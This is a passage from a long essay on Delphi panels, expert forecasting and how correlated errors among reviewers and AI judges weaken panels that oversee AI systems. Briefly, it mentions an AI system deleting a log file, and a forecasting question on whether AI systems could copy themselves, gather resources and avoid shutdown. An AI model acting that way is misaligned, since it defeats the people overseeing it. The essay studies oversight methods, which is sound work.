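
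This model explains only part of what Dalkey found. Under the model, holdouts who start out more accurate than the whole group stay more accurate. But the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts in 94 cases before feedback and in 125 afterwards. A median changes only when somebody crosses it, so people who only move closer to it can't improve it. Dalkey found that among students equally far from the median, those who were further from the truth changed their answers more. He suspected that feedback led people to use knowledge they hadn't used the first time, but his data couldn't show how.

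### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

In both examples, the gap between the holdouts and the movers shrinks by a fifth. The group's error also shrinks by a fifth when the holdouts are exactly right, but it grows by 30% when they are wrong. Someone who saw only the answers would see the same progress towards agreement in both cases.

Dalkey found that in the first round, a wider spread of answers meant a larger error on average. By the second round the answers were much closer together, but the error had not fallen to match, and he concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". A narrow range of final answers therefore makes a panel look more reliable than it is.

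The first-round spread is a better guide, though still a rough one. For single questions, its correlation with the error was only 0.26. It became more useful when Dalkey combined it with the students' ratings of their own competence or confidence, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. When the average rating was at least 3, the group's median was typically off by about 15% if the answers were close together, and by a factor of about 2.6 if they were widely spread. An overseeing panel could use both measures to decide which estimates need more evidence.

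Self-ratings did not help pick out the most accurate students. Whenever Dalkey selected those who rated themselves highest, they were no more accurate than the whole group.

### Sackman's critique

In 1974 RAND, which had invented the Delphi method, published Harold Sackman's critique of it, *Delphi Assessment*. Sackman examined about 150 studies and concluded that companies and governments should stop using Delphi until somebody had established its scientific basis.

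Sackman's main criticism was that panellists conform to the median, which they take to be the "correct" answer, without really coming to agree. He compared this to a 1930s experiment in which people in a dark room watched a fixed point of light. The light seemed to drift, and people in groups soon reported similar movements. He also suspected that some holdouts eventually gave in to avoid another tedious questionnaire.

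In another old experiment he cites, 246 people estimated how many members the American Communist Party would have the following year. With no information, the middle half of their estimates ran from 100,000 to a million. They then saw membership figures that the experimenter had secretly multiplied by five, and the range narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. The true figure was about 35,000. (This is harsher than a Delphi study, since people have more reason to trust official statistics than a summary of other people's guesses.)

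Dalkey's results support Sackman's view that the median has a strong influence. But that influence can improve an estimate, as in the first worked example, where the movers only follow the group. Unlike the light in the dark room, Dalkey's questions had right answers, and the medians moved towards those answers more often than away from them.

Sackman had a stronger case against the comparisons with meetings. Dalkey chose the leaders of his discussion groups at random. A 1966 experiment by Robert Campbell found Delphi groups better at forecasting economic figures, but its discussion groups had no leader and a fixed time for each topic. Sackman thought a competent chair might have changed the result. He also cites a 1970 study by Farquhar in which face-to-face groups were much better than Delphi groups at estimating the effort needed for a complex software project.

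Many Delphi questions were also too vague to have a right answer. Sackman's example is "When will mass information utilities become commonplace?" Panellists could reasonably answer anything from the sixteenth century to the twenty-first, depending on whether they thought of printed books, telephones, television or home computers. Sackman complained that panellists often spent less than a minute on such questions. Dalkey's students, though, were most accurate when they had about 30 seconds to answer, but Dalkey cautioned that harder questions might need longer.

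His last objection is that everyone involved can avoid responsibility for the estimate. The facilitator can say that it belongs to the panel, each anonymous panellist can blame the others, and whoever commissioned the study can say that the experts decided. A panel that helps decide whether to release an AI system could avoid this problem if the facilitator recorded who gave each answer.

Two replies to Sackman appeared in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were badly run but argued that this didn't discredit the method. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had judged Delphi as a source of scientific data, when its purpose was to collect considered judgements. Neither reply settles whether Delphi makes estimates more accurate, because that requires experiments on questions with known answers.

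### Comparisons with other methods

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright tallied the results of experiments comparing Delphi with statistical groups, whose members' separate estimates are averaged, and with interacting groups, which hold an ordinary discussion.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
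| Interacting groups | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi had no effect and each study that found a difference were a coin toss, a record at least as good as its 12 to 2 against simple averages would occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as good as its 5 to 1 against meetings about 11% of the time. So the evidence that Delphi beats a simple average is stronger than the evidence that it beats a meeting. These counts don't show how large the advantage was, and unpublished failures could make them too favourable, as with meeting software.

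Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the method as RAND conceived it. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, adds that the few validation studies often left out relevant details of how researchers ran them.

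*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reports a later experiment that tested these four methods with 227 students in 44 groups, most with four to six members. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

Some groups held an ordinary meeting, and others used a two-round Delphi with comments. A third set used the nominal group technique, in which members write down estimates, discuss them, and then privately write down new ones. The rest used a prediction market, in which participants buy and sell contracts and the final price is the group's estimate.

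| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Estimate, discuss, estimate again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The differences among the four methods could be due to chance, but Delphi was the only one that clearly beat the average of its members' initial estimates. Part of that gain may come from how Graefe and Armstrong combined the estimates rather than from the second round. They used the mean of the first estimates and the median of the last ones, and a median is less sensitive to a few extreme guesses.

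Participants preferred the two methods that involved conversation, rating them as more cooperative and effective than Delphi. But participants in Delphi groups had the most confidence in their group's answers, even though they noticed the most disagreement, and those in ordinary meetings had the least confidence.

An organisation that would otherwise agree on a number in an unstructured meeting risks little accuracy by using Delphi instead. Having people write down estimates before and after a discussion would probably work about as well as Delphi, and it takes an afternoon instead of months.

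### Reasons, panel size and who changes their mind

Dalkey found no benefit from sharing reasons, but his students had only opinions to exchange, and he noted that he had never tested feeding back hard information. Graefe and Armstrong also chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, and they expected structured methods to help more when group members know different things. If one reviewer saw the system delete a log file, the others can't learn this from a median, but they can take it into account if the facilitator's summary includes the log entry.

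Reasons may also make people more selective about changing their minds. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate.

Larger panels are more accurate in the first round because pooling more estimates cancels more of the individual errors. In Dalkey's data, the error of the median was still falling when groups reached 29 people. Whether larger panels also gain more from the second round is hard to test. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) say in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that a proper comparison of panels of five and nine would need about 840 participants. They found two earlier studies, one with a single panel of each size and the other with at most seven, and neither showed a consistent benefit from larger panels.

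Bolger and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating the rest of the panel. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events. After answering each one, participants saw between 6 and 18 answers that other people had given earlier, each with a reason. On every question, two thirds of these answers contradicted the participant's own. The size of the simulated panel did not affect how much the forecasts improved. Overall, people were no more likely to change their answers when they saw three different reasons on each side instead of one.

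People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, while people who felt surer of their first answer were no less likely to change it. This is a problem for Dalkey's explanation, which depends on people keeping their first answers because they know more. A closed-minded panellist who knows little may also keep their answer, and a second round would then give it extra weight.

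Some Delphi studies also show panellists how confident the others are. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that confidence may signal status instead of expertise. Dalkey could not identify the better estimators from their self-ratings, which is another reason to leave individual confidence out of the feedback. The facilitator can still collect it to judge how reliable the group's answer is.

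### Panels that include language models

A language model can answer a questionnaire in seconds, so several researchers have used models as panellists. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) points out that a study with language models can create its experts instead of having to find willing ones, as an ordinary Delphi study must. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. All were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model.

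Other researchers keep people on the panel. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes combining AI with human experts because large panels, some with more than 100 people, are expensive to assemble and their written answers are hard to summarise.

Lorenz and Fritz ran the most detailed tests. Each panel had five members, all running on the same model but instructed to act as different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In one set of tests, the panel saw how often other AI agents had succeeded at hacking tasks and estimated the success rate of an agent whose result was hidden. Panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, were off by between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average success rate would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

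Those panels answered only once, so the result shows that the models can estimate well but not that a second round helps them. Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds when they repeated earlier human-expert studies with models. In one of those studies, two human panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one human panel on average, while the two human panels differed by 16.6. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so this comparison measures agreement with people, not accuracy.

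In a two-round study of ransomware, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. The same simulated expert running on two different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. Each panel ran on a single model, so feedback brought its members closer together but barely changed the disagreement between models. An organisation that looked only at the final spread within one panel would greatly underestimate the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the differences between models instead.

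Copies of a model can also misread a question in the same way. In the ransomware study, panels had to estimate how much a victim who pays a ransom hands over. According to their briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Four of the five members of each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Feedback couldn't correct the mistake because nearly everyone had made it. Lorenz and Fritz found it by reading the panellists' reasons, and it disappeared when they reworded the question and ran the panels again.

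Collecting reasons is therefore worthwhile even if sharing them with the panel doesn't improve its estimates, because they can reveal that the panel has misread the question. A human panel could make the same mistake, but reconvening it to answer a corrected question could take months. Lorenz and Fritz also reran a study of rising sea levels with newer measurements of the ice sheets, and GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. An overseeing group's evidence changes with every new version of a model, so the main attraction may be that the exercise can be repeated quickly.

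### When another round is worthwhile

A second round can help only if the panellists' first answers differ. If the true value is 100 but everyone first answers 180 because they have all read the same misleading report, the summary will contain nothing to correct them.

The panellists who keep their estimates must also be closer to the truth, on average, than those who change theirs. This is plausible when some panellists have worked on the problem and the others know that they haven't, but less plausible when a panellist has a stake in the answer. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing an AI system might put its risk at 1% in every round, whatever the summary contains. Anonymity would hide the manager's rank, but the procedure would still move the average towards 1%.

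An organisation could test a panel before relying on it. The facilitator would have the panel answer practice questions from the same field in two rounds, using questions whose answers are already known. The facilitator would then compare the first-round errors of panellists who kept their answers in the second round with the first-round errors of those who changed them. If those who kept their answers were no more accurate, the first-round median would be the safer estimate. Even if they were more accurate, two rounds might be enough, because the questionnaire groups in Dalkey's comparison with meetings answered four times and were most accurate in the second round.

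## How expert panels have done on real questions

Most experiments on Delphi used almanac questions, whose answers anyone could look up. A panel overseeing AI has to judge questions that don't have known answers yet, such as whether a research result will hold or what next year's models will do. Some panels have judged questions like these and later seen the outcome. They were moderately good at telling sound research from unsound, but poor at predicting when new technology, including AI, would arrive. Their published success rates also depend heavily on how generous the scoring was.

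### The world of 1984, as experts saw it in 1964

The best-known early Delphi study is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). It had 82 respondents, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, in six panels on subjects such as automation, space and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For most developments, the forecast was the panel's median estimate of the year by which the development had an even chance of happening.

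Gordon and Helmer used the answers to describe the world of 1984, with a permanent base on the Moon, crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and machines that translated languages. By 2000, they forecast fusion power, control of regional weather, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, and people on Mars.

Theodore Gordon looked back on the study decades later in a handbook chapter, also called *The Delphi Method*. In what he called a "cursory review", he listed 13 forecasts that had been on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automatic translation, and five big misses, including fusion power and the Mars landing. That is 72% correct, but he didn't compare the predicted dates with the actual ones. The panel expected translating machines by 1984, and good ones arrived decades later. He also counted "psychotropic drugs" as a success, but the item in the study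 was the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change people's personalities, which goes well beyond doctors prescribing antidepressants.

RAND's own retrospective, Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), is light-hearted and at times just as forgiving. For example, one expert had expected people to breed intelligent apes and whales for menial work, and Bauman points out that navies were already training marine mammals to find mines.

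The population forecast is easier to score because it is a number. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, and Bauman notes that it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020, about 80 years ahead of the forecast. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that the panel's figures were well below a simple continuation of past growth. The population was growing by about 2% a year in the early 1960s, and 37 more years at that rate would have given about 6.4 billion, an error of 0.3 billion compared with the panel's error of 1 billion.

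Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and they tried rewording some between rounds. When they first asked the automation panel about machine intelligence, at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and finally explained that "understand" meant only answering printed questions. The middle half of the answers narrowed to between 1984 and 2000, with a median of 1990. The panel now agreed on what it was forecasting, but its forecast was still wrong, because no computer could do this in 2000.

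Across the study, repeating a question typically shrank the range of the middle half of answers to about five eighths of its original width, but the ranges were still wide. When the median forecast put an event *x* years ahead, the middle half of answers ran on average from about two thirds of *x* to five thirds of *x*. For an event forecast for 2000, 36 years away, that range would be 1988 to 2024.

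### How Japan's surveys came to be 70% right

Japan has the longest record. Its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. Each survey asks thousands of experts, over two rounds, when hundreds of developments will happen within the next 30 years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true by the ninth survey, in 2009.

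That figure includes topics that had only partly come true. Japan's Institute for Future Engineering separated the two in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of the surveys' realisation rates. It gives the position about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of scoring | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
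| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey was therefore 68% right if a partial success counts in full, 39% right if it counts as half, and 10% right if it doesn't count. Full successes fell partly because the questions changed. Later surveys had more questions about whether a technology would be in widespread use, and it's hard to say when "widespread" begins, so the judges often chose "partly".

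The judges were very generous with some of the partial successes. In the fifth survey, in 1992, the experts expected AI that "mimics the thought process in the brain" to be developed in 2017. The judges marked this as partly realised in 2009, eight years early. They gave the same mark to explaining the neurobiological basis of human emotion.

The judges also did not compare forecast years with actual years because, as Yokoo explains, it is often hard to pin down when something was realised. Without a deadline, an unrealised forecast can still become a success later, and successes are hardly ever reversed, so the success rate tends to rise over time. *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), in which the institute scored the next surveys, covered 1,596 topics, including 147 from the fifth survey that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. The total success rate was again about 70%. A topic could count as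 a partial success if its definition was unclear but it had been realised to some extent, so vague wording could earn a forecast credit.

A set of forecasts with a deadline did worse. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who were not a Delphi panel, listed 100 innovations they thought likely before 2000. About 45% came true, though Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found many of the forecasts too ambiguous to judge easily. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates that such innovations were very likely.

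Where forecast dates in the Japanese surveys can be compared with actual dates, some were too early and others too late. In life science, the fifth survey placed 46 topics after 2010, and the judges marked 29 of them as at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two came early. Shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the sixth survey's experts forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo considers this a typical weakness of reporting the median, since a few panellists may have seen the breakthrough coming and the median would not show it.

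By contrast, the forecast dates for preventing the spread of cancer kept moving later. Experts in the 1977 survey expected a practical method in 1993, those in the 1982 survey in 1999 or 2003, those in the 1987 survey in 2002 or 2005, and those in the 1992 survey in 2007 or 2011. (Medicine and life science panels gave separate dates.) Each forecast was 15 to 21 years ahead. Each new panel could have seen that its predecessors had been too hopeful, but still predicted a similar wait.

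The second round probably did little to correct such errors. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questions made the forecast date two or three years later on about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the range of answers on about half. A shift of that size would not have corrected the cancer forecasts, let alone the one about cloning.

### Judging other people's research

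Reviewers of an AI system usually judge something that already exists, which is easier than predicting the year 2000. The closest large test is repliCATS, an Australian project in which small groups judged whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, that is, whether a new study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The reviewers had not done the research themselves, and researchers later tested some of the claims in new studies.

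The procedure, called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), is related to Delphi. Each reviewer first investigates the paper independently, judges how credible its central claim is and comments on the reasons (repliCATS, 2024). The reviewers then compare and discuss their judgements. Each privately makes a second estimate, and the organisers combine these. A similar procedure did nearly as well as Delphi in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment.

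The project tested its method on claims whose replication results the organisers already knew. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), five groups of five people with relevant expertise judged 25 claims, each with at least one completed replication. They classified 21 of the 25 (84%) correctly. If we picked at random one claim that replicated and one that didn't, there was a 94% chance that the groups had given the first a higher probability of replicating.

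In a project published in 2015 that repeated 100 psychology studies, only 36% of the new studies found a significant effect. Someone who predicted that every study would fail to replicate would therefore have been right about 64% of the time, compared with 84% for the repliCATS groups. Prediction markets are a harder comparison. Michael Gordon and colleagues reported in 2021 that markets run alongside several replication projects had classified 73% of 103 findings correctly. The repliCATS groups scored higher, but on different claims and only 25 of them. With so few claims, a method whose true accuracy was about 70% could score 84% with a little luck.

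Expert panels did less well in a later test. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (2024), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues describe how groups of experts and groups of beginners judged whether 100 claims from early papers about the COVID-19 pandemic would replicate. Of the 29 claims tested in new replications, the experts classified 61% correctly and the beginners 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. The beginners changed their estimates more after discussion than the experts did.

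The pandemic papers were new work in a new field, so reviewers had less experience of which kinds of result tended to hold up. AI research probably resembles them more than it resembles the established psychology in the first test. Experience brought no clear advantage, which is also discouraging because organisations normally look for experienced people when they set up a review panel.

The project showed that groups can do this on a large scale. Its platform collected judgements on 3,432 claims from 637 participants, or about 27 claims per participant if five people judged each claim. But nobody has tried to replicate most of those claims, so the accuracy of most of the judgements is unknown.

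### Forecasting AI

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, a nonprofit called the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked participants about threats to humanity over the next century, along with many shorter-term questions it could score sooner. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

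Ezra Karger and colleagues describe the design in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

The institute scored the first batch of questions in 2025. Four of them were about AI. One asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which happened in July 2025. The others asked about the best scores on standard tests. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened:

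| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, and the superforecasters did so by more. On the olympiad, the experts gave the true outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their forecast was still poor. A common measure of forecast error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. By this measure, the superforecasters' error was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have had an error of 0.25.

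The gold medal came in 2025, but the median superforecaster had expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

Over all the questions the institute scored, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants did not underestimate technology in general, since they overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen. The four AI results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have got all four wrong.

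In 2025, the institute began a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month, the institute asks new questions of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Experts and superforecasters mostly agree, but where they differ, the experts usually expect faster progress, as they did in 2022.

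In an early round, the experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI would remain a useful assistant without transforming much. The deadline is four years away, so nobody can score these forecasts yet. But some models can already finish a week's work on their own, which makes 28% look high for the slow scenario, at least in software.

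### Whether talking narrowed the gap

Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed very little on the question that mattered most to its organisers, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger and colleagues found little convergence in general, and the largest disagreements were about AI.

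For a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants spent weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither side moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point.

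Dalkey's students readily moved towards the median, perhaps because they knew they were guessing. In the AI debates, superforecasters could discount the experts' views because people who choose to study AI risk were probably worried to begin with, and experts could discount the superforecasters' views because generalists might not have understood the technology.

The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the questions it had scored and their views on long-run risk, so the experts' smaller errors on mathematics tests don't show that 3% is closer to the truth than 0.38%. This gives an oversight panel a reason to report both figures when two camps disagree this much. A median across them would mostly reflect how many people the organiser invited from each side.

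### Feedback, base rates and speed

Panels seem to do best on questions whose answers will be known soon. In *Delphi Method*, McKiernan cites a 1977 case in which a Delphi panel forecast a new product's sales over its first two years to within 4% or 5%, while quantitative methods were off by 10% to 15% and the company's usual unstructured forecasts by about 20%. It is a single case, but Mullins likewise reports that technology forecasts had been less accurate when they looked more than ten years ahead, and more accurate when they were based on quantitative information.

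Disagreement within a panel and low confidence in its own competence may also be better signs of error on short-range forecasts than on factual questions. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave eight groups of about 20 people 40 questions about the near future, and could later score 32 of them. The spread of a group's answers and its rating of its own competence tracked its accuracy more closely on the forecasts than on almanac questions.

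Base rates, meaning how often or how fast something has happened before, helped in some of these cases. They would also have improved the 1964 population forecast and given the cancer panels reason for caution. In AI, it is hard to choose which base rate to use. Most predicted breakthroughs arrive late, which supports the superforecasters' caution, but test scores were already climbing quickly in 2022, which supports the experts. A panel could write down both base rates before it starts, so that it has to explain any departure from either.

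The speed of change is harder to allow for. By the time a panel has settled what one AI model can do in a typical three-round Delphi, a newer one may handle tasks twice as long. A panel on AI therefore needs questions that it can answer in days and answer again after every major release. Each question should have a date, a measurable threshold and a named person who will decide whether the event has happened. If that person has to choose between "yes" and "no", the panel will find out much sooner how accurate its answers are.

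## Combining many judgements, and what shared mistakes do

Once reviewers have answered separately, somebody has to combine their answers, usually by averaging numbers or counting votes. Both methods work because people's mistakes partly cancel out, but neither can remove a mistake that everybody makes. Simple mathematics shows how much accuracy a panel loses when its members tend to make the same mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that panels relying on AI assistants could lose a great deal.

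### Averaging estimates

In the invented case of the three reviewers who guessed how many flaws a program contained, the guesses were 12, 18 and 33, and the true number was 20. The average, 21, was closer than any of the guesses. A rule that holds for any set of estimates explains why:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the estimates and their average. The three guesses have squared errors of 64, 4 and 169, which average 79. Their squared distances from their average, 21, are 81, 9 and 144, which average 78. The squared error of the average is therefore 79 − 78, or 1.

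The squared error of a group's average judgement is never larger than the members' average squared error, though the best member may still do better than the group. Each person's error is the error of the average plus that person's distance from the average. If we square these sums and average them, the cross-terms cancel, because the distances above the average balance those below it. This leaves the squared error of the average plus the average squared distance from it, and the second term can't be negative. The result holds even if the members are neither expert nor independent.

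Now suppose misleading documentation lowers every guess by ten, to 2, 8 and 23. The average is 11, which is off by 9. The spread is still 78, but the average squared error has risen to 159. The difference is 81, which is 9 squared. Someone who sees only the guesses can't tell this case from the first one, because the reviewers disagree just as much in both.

Agreement alone doesn't improve the panel's answer either, as with Delphi panels. If all three reviewers in the first case adopted the average, the spread would disappear, but the panel's answer would still be 21.

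### Counting votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the equivalent result for votes in 1785. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

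| Independent voters | Correct majority if each is right 60% of the time | Correct majority if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

So enlarging a panel makes it worse when the question misleads most of its members. A good average score can hide this problem. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on two thirds of the cases but only 20% of the time on the rest, which look safe but aren't. Their average is 60%, and for that average the table gives a panel of 11 a correct majority 75% of the time. The real figure is about 66%, because the panel gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong. A panel of a thousand would do no better than 67%.

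The theorem also helps interpret a divided vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right. A vote of 2 to 0 would be equally strong evidence, because only the margin matters.

Members of a good panel often disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two will dissent about 61% of the time. A panel that hardly ever disagrees may be getting easy questions, or its members may not be independent.

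### What correlation costs

Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, knowing that one judge is wrong tells us nothing about the others, and if it is 1, they are always wrong together. Random errors in their average then vary as much as if the panel had only this many independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If *n* errors are independent and each has variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of *r* between errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which has the same effect as dividing *n* by this factor. As *n* grows, the reduced *n* approaches 1/*r*, so no panel can lower the variance more than 1/*r* independent judgements would.

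| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

At a correlation of 0.3, increasing the number of judges from 10 to 100 adds about as much as half an independent judge. An organisation would do better to spend its money on reducing the correlation, for example by giving reviewers different tools or evidence.

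The formula describes only random variation. It doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, and it doesn't account for constant bias, such as when documentation lowers every estimate by ten.

### Reviewers who ask the same assistant

Suppose 11 reviewers and the AI assistant they all use are each right 80% of the time. Each reviewer copies the assistant's answer on some share of the questions and decides independently on the rest.

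| Share of answers copied | Each reviewer is right | Correlation between errors | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 | 1% |
| 30% | 80% | 0.09 | 7% |
| 70% | 80% | 0.49 | 19% |

A manager who checked each reviewer separately would see no change, because each is as accurate as before. But at 70% copying, the 11 reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and the panel is wrong almost as often as the assistant.

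A more accurate assistant doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If it is right 95% of the time and reviewers copy 70% of its answers, each reviewer's accuracy rises from 80% to about 90%. But the panel's error rate also rises, from about 1% to 5%, because the majority is now wrong nearly every time the assistant is. This comparison favours the unaided panel because it assumes that its members err independently, when they would share some mistakes anyway. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found both tendencies in real people. They made smaller errors on objective tasks after talking to the AI, and AI advice made different people's choices more alike.

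### Are different assistants different enough?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using assistants from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would have produced a match only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

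Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judged which of two AI responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been by chance.

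*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

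By the same measure, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison favors people because Kohli drew the ten answers at random from the pooled human answers, which leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

AI models' forecasting errors seem even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both say 50% will be wrong by 50 points in the same direction whatever happens. The 0.77 figure therefore probably overstates how much the models share particular misconceptions. Spiro also found no sign that the models' biases had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website,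 but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

Correlations between pairs of models don't show how often an entire panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while at least one model in a larger group was right on every one of 130 graduate-level science questions. A panel still needs a way to tell which answer is right, and voting may not find it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

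### Accuracy matters as well as variety

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, it is

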